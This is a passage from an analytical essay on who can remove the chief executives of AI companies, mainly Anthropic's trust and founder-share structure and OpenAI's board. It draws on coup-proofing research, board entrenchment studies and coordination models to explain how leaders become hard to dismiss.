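| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
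| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

General matters include electing every director the trust doesn't choose, so the founders' share now controls the Amodeis' own two seats and the seat that investors with preferred stock used to fill. Ordinary investors control no seats. In the S-1, as quoted by Lichtenberg, Anthropic warned holders of Class A stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Amazon and Google have even less formal say, because their Class N stock turns into voting stock only when they sell it to an unaffiliated buyer.

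The trust decides who holds most of the board seats, and the founders decide nearly everything else that shareholders vote on. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, rightly warns against adding the trust's majority to the founders' 50.1 percent as if both were percentages of one vote.

#### How the trust could remove Dario Amodei

The trust cannot dismiss a chief executive directly. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says the trust can stop company decisions, while Popular AI notes that the S-1 gives it no authority over daily management or strategy. Both can be true if the trust acts through the directors it elects, and it would also have to act through them to dismiss Amodei.

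With all seven seats filled, four votes are enough to dismiss the leader, and the trust chooses four of the directors. All four would have to agree unless a director chosen by the founders joined them. The four OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 also needed all four votes. Unlike them, the trust can remove a director who hesitates and elect another.

Kreps's empty seat made it harder to dismiss Amodei in October. Under the S-1, the trust's directors form a majority of the board's authorized members, a count that includes vacant seats. With Kreps gone, the trust had three of the six sitting directors. If those three had voted to dismiss Amodei and the other three had voted to keep him, the motion would have tied. The chief executive normally breaks ties, according to loops, but not when he has a conflict of interest, as he plainly would in a vote on his own job. A tied motion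 normally fails, so Amodei would have stayed. The power to dismiss a leader can therefore depend on filling vacant seats before a dispute starts.

Even a successful vote to dismiss Amodei as chief executive would not remove him from the board. His seat depends on the general vote, so his fellow founders would decide whether he kept it. The new chief executive might have to work under a board that included Amodei and was chaired by his sister.

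KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei also sits on the committee that handles board nominations and governance. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on such a committee, but it exempts a "controlled company", where a single holder or group controls most of the votes for directors. Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because of the trust's power over the board. The trust is meant to be independent of management, but its power has made it easier for a manager to help choose directors.

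#### How the founders' share votes

The special share belongs to a company, not to Dario Amodei personally. The company's members are the Amodeis, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah, and a majority of them decides how to vote the share. Dario Amodei owned only about 2 percent of Anthropic before the offering, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, so ordinary shares would have given him a similarly small vote.

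If all seven founders take part in a yes-or-no decision, four of them can direct 50.1 percent of the general vote. The Amodeis, voting together, need the support of two of the other five founders, and outvoting them takes four of those five.

The founders can deadlock if one abstains and the rest split three to three, or if one leaves and the remaining six divide evenly. Their share then votes in the same proportions as the Class A stock, so if 60 percent of the Class A votes go against a director, 60 percent of the founders' votes do too. Only in a deadlock, therefore, could outside shareholders determine whether Amodei keeps his board seat.

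As founders leave, fewer people control the share. When three remain, two of them can direct it. The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders. Anyone planning a removal should also find out whether a dismissed founder still counts as a "continuing" founder, because that determines whether the former chief executive could still help direct a majority of the general vote.

#### Who can override the trust

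Nobody outside the trust appears to choose its trustees. They serve one-year terms and elect their successors, according to loops, who adds that the unpublished trust agreement may contain further rules. In October, four of the five places were filled: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Four trustees could split two to two, so the rule for ties also needs to be looked up.

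Published descriptions disagree about whether others can override the trust as a whole, partly because the rules have changed. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), a Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance post by the lawyers who drafted the arrangement, describes the trust's original purpose as letting a group of experts in AI and ethics elect a majority of the board over time. But the company's charter let shareholders change the trust if enough of them agreed. Longterm Wiki (2026), an online reference, records that the threshold rose in November 2025. One way to make such a change depended on 75 percent of the founders' voting common stock, and another needed 85 percent of all voting power.

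In June 2026, Fortune still reported that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust. By October, that power was no longer visible in the charter. Under the version adopted in September, loops found, shareholders could convert the trust's special share into ordinary stock only with the consent of the trust and large majorities of several share classes. Loops presumed that any way to dissolve the trust without its consent must be in the unpublished trust agreement. A voting agreement, also unpublished, might restrict which directors the trust can choose.

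Anthropic replaced those arrangements in its S-1. Mowshowitz (2026) read the filing closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and concluded that the founders and employees, acting together, can overrule the trust. His description is the one to rely on, because the earlier ones cover rules that Anthropic was about to change. The employees' share in this power also explains why a company would issue them stock that has no financial value and lets them vote on only a few matters.

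On this reading, the trust is well protected against investors but much less protected against founders and employees, the people most likely to defend a popular chief executive. The letter that nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed in 2023 had no legal force, and the directors could have ignored it and lost their workforce. At Anthropic, a similar majority might not need to threaten to leave. If four of the seven founders sided with the leader and enough employees voted with them, they could lawfully overrule the trust.

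How easily they could do so depends on the voting threshold and the notice period. If an override needed only a bare majority of employees, they could achieve it in a crisis like OpenAI's. A higher threshold or a long notice period would give the trustees time to explain their reasons and perhaps change some minds. Before a dispute begins, a trustee or director should get the exact figures from the charter in force since the offering.

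The effect of any percentage there depends on the founders' share. Suppose, for illustration, that the old 85 percent rule applied to the general vote today. The founders would start with 50.1 percent of the vote and need another 34.9 points to abolish the trust, or about 70 percent of the Class A votes. Without the special share, a group would need 85 percent of the Class A votes to do the same.

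#### After the founders leave

Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone, because the founders' share has an expiry date and the trust's does not. The Class A shareholders would then elect the remaining directors. According to KSL, the board would divide into three groups of similar size, serving staggered three-year terms. Companies once commonly used this arrangement to slow hostile takeovers. If the three seats outside the trust's control were in different groups, investors would need three annual elections to replace all three directors, and would still have chosen only three of the seven.

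A later chief executive without a founder's standing would be the easiest for the trust to remove. The trustees could choose a board majority willing to act, and the founders would no longer have a special share they could use to resist. Anthropic has also prepared for the trust's own share passing to someone else. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. The effect of that duty would depend on whether people were prepared to enforce it.

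### Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is both chief executive and chair, and he holds a majority of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. The directors could vote to dismiss him, but he could replace them at the next election, so the dismissal would last only if he accepted it.

Alphabet, which owns Google, differs because its founders no longer run it. Larry Page and Sergey Brin both sit on the board and together hold a majority of the votes, which Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, cannot use to protect himself. Directors who dismissed him against the founders' wishes could lose their seats, but they would be secure if they had the founders' support.

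SpaceX took over Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026, so control of xAI now depends first on who controls SpaceX. Musk is SpaceX's chief executive and holds most of its votes. Replacing the head of the AI business would not reduce his control, since the person in that job answers to him.

Many investors have accepted terms like these. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Since 1980, such technology companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4. This doesn't show that protecting a founder improves results, because founders of the most promising companies can demand extra votes when investors are eager to buy, and those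 companies' shares might have risen as much without the extra votes.

### Where each chain leads

| Company | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who chooses those people | Who can override the choosers or change the rules | Where the chain leads back to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The business's board | The Foundation; other shareholders can remove two of seven directors in twelve months | Foundation directors choose their own successors; the attorneys general can agree to modify the 2025 terms | Nearly the same people sit on both boards, and Altman had a seat on each at the restructuring |
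| Anthropic | The board | The trust for a majority of seats, the founders' share for the rest | The founders and employees acting together, on Mowshowitz's reading | Dario Amodei is one of seven founders who direct 50.1% of general votes |
| Meta | The board | Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg has the deciding shareholder vote | Immediately, because he can replace the directors |
| Alphabet | The board | Page and Brin, if they agree | Page and Brin have the deciding shareholder votes | To the two founders, and not to Pichai |
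| SpaceX, including xAI | The SpaceX board | Musk | Musk has the deciding shareholder vote | Immediately, because he can replace the directors |

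## How leaders make themselves hard to remove

Legal rules determine who may dismiss a leader, but a leader who stays in office for years gets to choose many of the people who would have to go along with a dismissal, and sometimes those who would vote on it. Rulers do this with their armies, and chief executives can do it with their senior staff and, over time, their boards.

### Quinlivan's five techniques

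Syria had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Asad took power in November 1970 and was still president in 1999. That year, Quinlivan described five coup-proofing techniques that Syria, Iraq and Saudi Arabia shared.

Rulers fill the posts that matter most in a coup with people tied to them by family, religion or region, and recruit more widely for everything else. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein's party kept files recording each member's tribe, which he used to put trusted people in key positions and move those he doubted to marginal ones. He also married two of his daughters to important officials. His tribe made up about 0.1 percent of the population, which was far too few people to staff an army but enough to fill the posts whose holders could start or stop a coup.

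Leaders also build a second armed force as a counterweight to the army. Asad had the Defense Companies, which guarded Damascus under his brother Rifaat. In late 1983 Asad fell ill and began to suspect that Rifaat meant to succeed him. He brought other loyal units into the capital, and the two sides faced each other for about a month before Rifaat backed down. Asad later sent him abroad and cut the Defense Companies to the size of an ordinary division. He could do this because he had more than one counterweight and Rifaat did not command them all.

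Leaders set up security agencies that have overlapping duties, watch the army and one another, and report separately to the leader. Iraq's Baath regime added more agencies after June 1973, when the party's only security chief, Nazim Kzar, nearly overthrew the regime.

Quinlivan argues that training officers well helps protect a ruler from coups, because skilled officers understand how much force they would need to beat a rival unit. Plotters will therefore want more units on their side, and recruiting them creates more chances for someone to report the plot. All three states he studied built full systems of military schools. The Saudi air force also restricted fuel on training flights, which limited how far its pilots could fly.

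These methods cost money. Ibn Saud, the founder of Saudi Arabia, rewarded loyal tribes with gold and rifles, and his successors used oil revenue to subsidize whole groups.

Companies have lawful, ordinary versions of most of these. A chief executive hires former colleagues, has several executives report separately, and pays staff in shares. Mira Murati complained that Sam Altman set OpenAI's executives against each other, which would have something like the effect of rival agencies, whether or not he intended it. There are good business reasons to do nearly everything on the list, so finding it at a company is weak evidence of why the leader did it.

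Quinlivan's argument about training may apply best to AI companies. Ilya Sutskever blamed Altman's rushed dismissal on the board's inexperience. More experienced directors might have prepared better, but they might also have seen how much could go wrong and never voted to remove him.

### Rotation and what it leaves behind

Many rulers also move commanders from post to post before their troops become attached to them, and evidence from Spain suggests they have reason to. In the coup of July 1936, the army split and much of the formal chain of command broke down. Calafate, Carvalho and Salgado (2025) compared officers who had served under a future rebel leader with officers who had held the same posting a few years earlier or later, under someone else. Those who had served under the rebel were 13 percentage points more likely to join the rebellion, even though he no longer had authority over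 them.

Rotating commanders has mixed effects on a leader's security. A commander who moves every two years has less time to win over any one unit, but leaves former subordinates all over the army. A chief executive who reassigns a popular research head may also get mixed results, since the old team can still follow that person's lead in a dispute.

### Why a frightened ruler prefers a worse adviser

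Choosing people for loyalty usually means passing over abler ones. "Dictators and Their Viziers", a 2011 paper by the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, explains this trade-off between loyalty and competence. In their account, able viziers (a ruler's chief ministers) are dangerous because they are better at judging when betrayal will benefit them, not because they are less loyal by nature.

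In a simplified version of the model, someone plots against the ruler and invites the vizier to join. With probability q the plot is strong and will succeed if the vizier joins. Otherwise it is weak and will fail. The vizier cannot see whether the plot is strong, but judges this correctly with probability a. This probability measures the vizier's ability and lies between one half (guessing) and one. The vizier's payoff is w for staying loyal, B for joining a plot that succeeds, and −L for joining one that fails.

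If the vizier judges the plot to be strong, the chance that it really is strong is

p = qa / [qa + (1 − q)(1 − a)]

and the vizier gains by joining if pB − (1 − p)L > w, or equivalently if

p > (w + L) / (B + L).

Greater ability raises p and has no other direct effect in the model. An able vizier can therefore be confident enough to act when a mediocre one would not be.

Suppose that 30 percent of plots are strong, w is 2, and B and L are both 10. The vizier will join a plot only if more than 60 percent sure that it is strong. A vizier whose judgment is right nine times in ten will be 79 percent sure after judging a plot strong, and will join. One who is right six times in ten will be only 39 percent sure, and will stay loyal. So 27 percent of plots bring the ruler down when the abler vizier is in office (0.3 × 0.9), compared with none under the other.

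Now suppose that the ruler's loss from being removed would be 100 and that the able vizier's better work is worth 3. If the chance of a plot is 5 percent, appointing the able vizier adds an expected loss of 1.35 (0.05 × 0.27 × 100), so the ruler does better with the able vizier. If the chance is 20 percent, the expected loss is 5.4, and the ruler does better with the mediocre one. Paying the able vizier enough to stay loyal would mean raising w from 2 to about 5.9, and that increase is also more than the better work is worth.

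The result changes when a failed plot does less harm to the plotters. A senior manager who backs a failed dismissal risks a job and perhaps some shares. If L falls from 10 to 2 and nothing else changes, a vizier needs to be only 33 percent sure, and even the mediocre one joins the plot. A deputy's poor judgment therefore probably protects a chief executive less than it protects a dictator, and personal ties and shared interests should matter more.

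In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the two economists called their work a "toy model", which is good for showing roughly how things work but often impractical for precise forecasts. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach credits it as the first model of the trade-off in an autocracy. He and two colleagues are working on a model in which the subordinate can try to take the ruler's place, which would be closer to the situation at a company whose most likely next chief executive already works there.

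McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, show that a ruler who knows how severe an outside threat is can always keep the army loyal with some mix of benefits and constraints. However, the constraints sometimes make the army worse at fighting.

#### Testing it in a laboratory

Bausch (2018), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Inefficiencies*, ran experiments in which he controlled the threat leaders faced, to avoid comparing frightened rulers with secure ones. Participants formed groups, and each group's leader chose a general to fight a war in every round. Everyone in the group shared the result, which gave the leader a reason to pick the best general. In some groups a general could attempt a coup, in others the members elected their leader, and in the rest the leader could not lose office.

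One experiment tested whether leaders appoint loyal generals. Some generals came from the leader's own subgroup and others from outside it, and leaders who faced coups were more likely than those who didn't to choose a loyal general over a better one. The other experiment tested whether leaders rotate their generals. A general gained experience from each war, win or lose, so a leader who kept using the same one was building up a possible rival. Leaders who faced coups rotated their generals more.

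Bausch's experiments made coup-proofing less attractive than it might be in real life. The groups fought in every round, so a weak general was always a disadvantage, and leaders who fell to a coup kept what they had earned from the war. Participants still gave up performance for safety. The threat of a coup alone can therefore produce this behaviour, at least among people playing for small sums under rules they know. The effect could be larger or smaller in an army or a company, where a leader has to guess who is loyal.

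Leaders did not simply favour their own subgroup. When the strongest general came from that subgroup, leaders who faced coups chose that general 92.4 percent of the time, slightly less often than leaders in the other groups did, probably because some of those generals had already attempted a coup.

### Rulers purge when they are safe

Rulers may want to remove rivals when they feel most threatened, but a rival who sees this coming could strike first. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad. Within 17 hours the army had seized the main state buildings and arrested Sharif.

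Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, argues that rulers therefore wait until their rivals are weak. In her model, p₁ is the chance that a coup would succeed today and p₂ is the chance that it would succeed later if the ruler did nothing. A purge of size c cuts the later chance to p₂/(1 + c). The elites will put up with the purge as long as waiting leaves them no worse off than striking now, which means that

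p₂/(1 + c) ≥ p₁.

If a coup has a 20 percent chance of succeeding today and would have a 50 percent chance next year, the ruler can purge rivals until next year's chance is also 20 percent, and nobody gains by acting early. If the chance is 50 percent today and 20 percent next year, any purge would make an immediate coup even more tempting, so the ruler leaves the rivals alone.

Sudduth tested this on 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003. She counted the removal or demotion of an officer or security chief as a purge only if the person was a popular potential rival, had criticised the ruler's policies, or was suspected of plotting. She did not count dismissals for incompetence. By this definition, rulers carried out purges in 320 of about 3,200 years of rule, or roughly one year in ten.

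Rulers who had themselves taken power in a coup were less likely than others to be overthrown by one in their first three years or so, and more likely to carry out purges in their first six years. Sudduth's explanation is that a successful coup shows everyone how many armed people back the new ruler, which deters waverers from attempting another, but this effect fades with time. More generally, rulers purged more, and targeted higher ranks, when their risk of losing office to a coup was low by their own country's standards. One weakness is that Sudduth estimated this risk from successful coups, so a ruler who had just survived several attempts could still count as safe.

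#### After a failed attempt

A failed attempt should give the ruler the same kind of opportunity, because it exposes the plotters and shows that the ruler could survive them. Sudduth made this argument earlier, under the name Koga, in *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*, but the main tests in her 2016 paper concern successful coups.

The direct evidence comes from a study of more than 23,000 cabinet members in dictatorships, summarised in *The Morning After* on the Journal of Politics blog. In the year after a failed coup, rulers replaced an extra 8 to 11 percent of the cabinet compared with years without an attempt. The highest-ranking ministers and those in charge of defence or diplomacy were most at risk, especially if they were new or came from outside the ruler's party. Loyal veterans with minor posts were no more likely than usual to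 be replaced.

Oswald, Walterskirchen and colleagues (2023) reran the analysis with different software and statistical methods in *Replication of The Morning After*, and the findings mostly held. The effect on the cabinet as a whole lost statistical significance in one model, which included every control and added measures of coup-proofing. The link between failed coups and purges is therefore fairly solid, though its exact size is less certain.

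If an attempt to dismiss a leader fails, the people who supported it, or who hold posts from which they could support another, are most at risk in the following year. A leader who returns with the signatures of 97 percent of the staff, as Altman did, has shown undecided people his strength, much as a successful coup would.

### How chief executives get friendlier boards

A chief executive usually cannot dismiss directors, but can influence who replaces them. The economists Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Weisbach described how in "Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO" (1998). Directors start out unsure how good the chief executive is and learn from the company's results. Good results make the chief executive hard to replace, so they can bargain for more pay and for new directors who will watch them less closely. Bad results weaken their position and make the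 board more likely to add independent directors or dismiss the chief executive.

In this account, a leader can become hard to remove without anyone planning it. A board that wants to keep a successful leader concedes a little more influence over each vacancy, and after several good years it may have lost the habit of checking on the leader. Like the dictators Sudduth studied, the leader gains power when already strong. By the time results turn bad, the directors who would have removed the leader may have left.

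In "Co-opted Boards" (2014), Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen studied data on large listed American companies from 1996 to 2010. They called directors co-opted if they joined the board after the current chief executive took office. The larger the share of co-opted directors, the weaker the link between poor results and the chief executive's dismissal. Chief executives with more co-opted directors were also paid more, but their pay did not follow performance more closely.

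Suppose boards with few co-opted directors dismiss 2 percent of chief executives after a good year and 8 percent after a bad one, while heavily co-opted boards dismiss 2 percent and 4 percent. In this invented example, the link between performance and dismissal is weaker at the heavily co-opted boards. The two kinds of board differ only after bad years, so comparing their overall dismissal rates is not enough.

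Formal independence was not enough to ensure that directors oversaw the chief executive. Coles, Daniel and Naveen found that the share of directors who were both independent and in place before the chief executive arrived predicted oversight better than the usual count of independent directors. But good chief executives may last long enough to see most of the board replaced, and their boards may be right to forgive a bad year. The study makes entrenchment more plausible as a general pattern, but it cannot show that any particular board is failing to oversee its chief executive.

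### OpenAI's board seats

OpenAI fits this measure poorly. Altman became chief executive in 2019, a year after Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley joined the board and two years before Helen Toner did. Of the directors who dismissed him, only Toner therefore counts as co-opted, yet she held out longer than Sutskever, who had been there from the start.

The dispute over Toner's seat shows why directors' joining dates can mislead. McCauley testified that Altman misrepresented her position on removing Toner. If accurate, her testimony is better evidence that he tried to shape the board than any count of joining dates, but it is one witness's account of a conversation between other people.

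Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined after Altman's return, also count as co-opted, but they joined under a settlement with the directors who had dismissed him and sat on the committee that had him investigated. The measure fails altogether at Anthropic because Dario Amodei has been chief executive since the company began, so every director who joined later counts as co-opted, including those the Long-Term Benefit Trust chose. For a company run by its founder, it is more useful to ask who proposed each director and who could have rejected them.

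### Who left OpenAI, and why it is hard to interpret

Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led a safety team together, both left OpenAI in May 2024, and Leike publicly criticised the company's priorities. Murati announced her departure that September, on the same day as Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a research vice president.

Sutskever and Murati, the two insiders who had built the case against Altman, were both gone within a year, as research on failed coups would lead one to expect. By contrast, about 6 percent of the staff letter's signers had left by September 2024. But this comparison makes the entrenchment explanation look stronger than it is, because Sutskever and Murati could each raise money for a company of their own, which most of the signers could not. Murati had also signed the letter and helped bring Altman back, and D'Angelo, who had voted for the dismissal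 and never signed the letter, kept his board seat.

The departures of 2026 fit the pattern less well. 24matins' *OpenAI secoué par une vague de départs au sommet* (2026) counted more than a dozen executives who had left between January and late August, among them Altman's main deputy, the chief operating officer and the head of marketing. Some left for health reasons. Others left during a reorganisation in which Altman was cutting expensive projects and favouring those that could earn money, as OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public. Chris Malone, who ran data centres, joined in March 2024, after Altman's dismissal, so he had no part in it. The departures also came more than two years after the dismissal, well outside the period the cabinet study covers.

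One change resembles Quinlivan's first technique. The product and infrastructure teams now report to Greg Brockman, who resigned in support of Altman within hours of the dismissal. Malone left after a reshuffle put his team under a vice president who reports to Brockman. But Brockman helped found OpenAI and built much of its early infrastructure, so a chief executive who wasn't worried about being removed might have made the same choice. According to 24matins, Brockman had lost most of his management duties when Altman took over in 2019. That makes his return to power more striking but doesn't explain it.

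#### Telling turnover from entrenchment

A raw count of departures cannot show whether a chief executive is pushing out critics, because fast-growing companies often lose executives and rivals pay well for them. It would help to know whether critics left at a higher rate than comparable colleagues. Suppose a company has 60 senior executives and 12 leave in a year. If five of the 60 had opposed the chief executive and four of those five left, critics left at a rate of 80 percent, compared with about 15 percent for everyone else (8 of 55). If only one of the five left, both groups left at the same rate, 20 percent.

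Sudduth's coding rules suggest checking whether the person who left was a plausible successor, had opposed the leader on policy, or had taken part in an earlier attempt to remove the leader. Records from before the departure are better evidence than statements made afterwards, when both sides have reasons to be polite. When the head of a division leaves after the company decides to close it, the reorganisation is probably the reason if it had been planned for months, but probably not if the plan appeared a week after that person complained to the board.

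When a safety head who voiced criticism leaves, even voluntarily, a chief executive who gives the job's powers to a close ally or leaves the post empty becomes harder to dismiss. Appointing a replacement with equal standing and the same access to the board gives the chief executive little protection. Directors can check this without guessing at motives by comparing who could bring them bad news directly before the departure with who can do so now.

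## Why people who want a leader gone fail to act together

Some leaders who lack a friendly board or loyal deputies stay in office because the people who want them gone are all waiting for one another. Each would act if enough others did, but none wants to act alone. This is a *coordination problem*, and Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that it explains why coups succeed or fail.

### Officers look for the winning side

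Singh thinks most officers in a coup are trying not to end up on the losing side, and that two other views miss this. Luttwak's handbook treats a coup much like a battle, which the faster and better-organised side wins. Other writers treat it as an election among officers, which goes to the side they prefer. In a passage quoted by Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, Singh describes a situation where "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing". Plotters can therefore win by what he calls "making a fact", which means convincing undecided officers that the army has already gone over to them, even if it hasn't.

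Singh drew on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and about 300 hours of interviews, according to the Naval War College's profile of him. The interviews helped him reconstruct seven attempts in Ghana between 1967 and 1981. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017) reports that most of the officers interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with whom they backed. They tried to back the likely winner, partly out of self-interest and partly because they felt responsible for their soldiers and didn't want to lose them in a hopeless fight. But the officers were explaining old choices, and those who backed a discredited cause have a reason to deny having believed in it.

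The successful Ghanaian coup of June 1979 shows how plotters can make a coup look as if it has already won. Flight Lieutenant Jerry Rawlings had been in custody since a failed attempt three weeks earlier. Soldiers freed him, and he announced on the country's only radio station that "the ranks have just taken over the destiny of this country", as allAfrica recounts. He begged his fellow officers not to stand in the soldiers' way, to avoid bloodshed. An officer listening at home learned that resistance was probably pointless and would get people killed, and that every other officer had just heard the same thing.

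The 1967 attempt is harder to interpret. The plotters controlled what people heard, and the confusion kept senior officers from opposing them, but then mid-ranking officers loyal to the government confronted and arrested them. Singh counts this near-success as support for his theory. The political scientist Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, thinks it shows that loyalty defeated good messaging. Both may be partly right. Most officers seem to have waited to see who would win, but a few were going to resist whatever the others did, and there were enough of them to stop the coup.

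Singh's best case against the battle theory is the Soviet coup of 1991, because it failed even though the plotters had the senior officers and most of the force on their side. Boris Yeltsin, who led the resistance, persuaded the public and much of the army that the plotters were weak and that their troops were deserting. The plotters came to doubt that their own soldiers would obey and called off the attack on parliament.

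### Why senior plotters do better

If coups depend on expectations, senior officers should succeed more often, because they have the contacts and standing to make a takeover look certain to succeed. In the data of Albrecht and colleagues, officers from the political elite, such as defence ministers and heads of the armed services, succeeded in 76.4 percent of their attempts, compared with 29 percent for all other officers. The two groups are separated more by political position than by rank. Gamal Abdel Nasser was a colonel in both of his Egyptian coups, but only the second, in 1954, counts as an elite coup, because by then he belonged to the ruling junta.

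Sutton (2016), in a review also called *Seizing Power*, finds the case studies more convincing than the statistics, which show that senior plotters succeed more often and that past successes are associated with later ones. The first pattern could simply mean that generals have more firepower. But majors and colonels command the fighting units directly, and a general can use a larger force only if those officers pass on the orders. Whether they do depends largely on what they expect one another to do. The 29 percent figure can't show which explanation is right, because it combines colonels with sergeants.

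Orbach objects that Singh leaves out the shared beliefs that determine whether an announcement is credible. In July 1944, the officers plotting against Hitler told their colleagues that the whole army had joined them. This persuaded some until the radio reported that Hitler was alive. Then even supporters deserted, because both sides assumed that German soldiers would not follow anyone against him. In Tokyo in February 1936, some undecided officers were drifting towards the rebels when the emperor ordered the revolt put down, and after that nobody with influence could back it. These cases weaken Singh's claim that ideology is irrelevant, but they fit his account of how officers choose, because even officers who cared nothing for the emperor would have expected everyone else to obey him. A founder whom employees consider irreplaceable may be protected in the same way, though less strongly.

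In Turkey in 2016, plotters seized the state broadcaster, but their coup failed. President Erdoğan addressed the nation through a phone held up on a private channel, and crowds surrounded the tanks. In On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers' Handbook, Military Coup Edition*, Singh attributes the failure to the plotters having a newsreader deliver an anonymous statement. A general who appears in person is risking everything, so viewers infer that the general expects to win. King Juan Carlos of Spain used a personal appearance to oppose a coup in 1981, when he denounced it on television in full uniform.

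### When it pays to join

Each officer faces much the same choice as Egorov and Sonin's vizier, but without a reward for staying loyal. Suppose that joining a successful removal gains a person *b*, joining a failed one costs *c*, and staying out brings no gain or loss. If *p* is the chance of success, the vizier's rule for joining becomes

p > c / (b + c).

If *b* is 1 and *c* is 4, the person joins only if the chance of success is above 80 percent. An executive who wants the leader gone but puts the chance of success at 75 percent will therefore stay quiet. If ten executives all reason this way, none of them will act, even though each would prefer a different leader.

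Plotters can lower the bar by threatening people who stay out. If a person who holds back from a successful removal loses *d*, the rule becomes

p > c / (b + c + d).

If *d* is also 4, the required chance of success falls from 80 percent to about 44 percent. An officer who fears a new junta as much as the old ruler has little reason to wait. A board that has just dismissed a chief executive can rarely threaten to punish staff who hesitated, because it needs them to keep working.

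### How one person can stop everyone

People have different amounts to gain and lose, so some will act earlier than others. In "Threshold Models of Collective Behavior" (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter described each person by a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will.

Suppose each of ten executives will demand the leader's removal once a certain number of the others have done so, and these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The first executive acts without waiting for anyone, the second then joins, those two are enough for the third, and the process continues until all ten have acted. If the second executive's threshold were 2 instead of 1 and the other nine thresholds stayed the same, the first executive would still act, but no one would join because everyone else would be waiting for at least two people.

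The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, yet an outsider would conclude that the first company was in open revolt and the second had one unhappy person. So the number of people who join an attempt is poor evidence of how many wanted it to succeed.

Granovetter's example assumes that people only watch one another. If they can also talk, the second and third executives, who now both have a threshold of 2, can agree to act together. Along with the first executive, that makes three people, which is enough for the fourth to join, and eventually all ten act. One private conversation is enough to restart the cascade, so a leader who fears removal has a reason to discourage such conversations.

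### Hidden opposition

The executives would coordinate more easily if they knew one another's views, but people who fear a leader often hide theirs. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, and used the idea in "Now Out of Never" (1991) to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised nearly everyone. Each citizen who kept quiet or joined an official parade made the regime look stronger to the others, who then had more reason to do the same. Once a few people protested openly without being punished, citizens who had needed only slightly more encouragement joined them, and the apparent support vanished within weeks. In a survey a few months later, 76 percent of East Germans said the revolution had totally surprised them, and only 5 percent said they had expected it. Even the 5 percent may be too high, since people tend to believe after an event that they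 had predicted it.

A chief executive's support can also look solid but be fragile. However, a board cannot use Kuran's argument to tell whether it is. Employees who admire their leader and employees who are afraid to complain both applaud at the company meeting, so a director who attributes all visible support to fear could justify a dismissal that hardly anyone wants.

### Private agreement and public acts

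Even people who have told a trusted colleague what they think may fail to act. Suppose two executives will each ask for the leader's removal only if the other does. A director tells each of them separately that the other is willing. Each now knows that the other agrees, but not whether the director has told the other the same thing. Each may therefore still expect the other to hold back, and so hold back too.

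If the director tells them both in the same room, that doubt disappears, because each sees the other hear it. Their agreement becomes *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Singh, who takes the idea from the political scientist Michael Chwe, told On the Media that Twitter spreads information well but privately, whereas people who hear a broadcast know that everyone else has heard it too.

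### What regular meetings do for a threat

A dictator's allies can seldom voice their doubts in public, so they judge a challenger's prospects through private channels. Boix and Svolik (2009), in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, model each ally's choice between joining the challenger and staying loyal. An ally who joins receives an offer worth *v*, less a punishment *r* if the rebellion fails. An ally who stays loyal receives *s* if the ruler survives and nothing otherwise. The rebellion succeeds if more than a share *k* of the allies join.

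If everyone knew *v* exactly, and it lay anywhere between zero and s + r, either outcome would be possible. The allies would rebel if they expected one another to rebel, and stay loyal if they expected loyalty. The result changes when each ally has only a slightly blurred, private view of *v*. An ally on the borderline can't tell whether the others have a better or a worse impression of the offer, so any turnout from nobody to everybody seems equally likely. The chance that turnout falls short of *k* is then simply *k*. Joining is worth v − kr on average and staying loyal is worth ks, so the ally joins if

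v > k(s + r).

If *s* is 1 and *r* is 4, a rebellion that needs half the allies requires an offer worth more than 2.5, and one that needs 80 percent of them requires more than 4.

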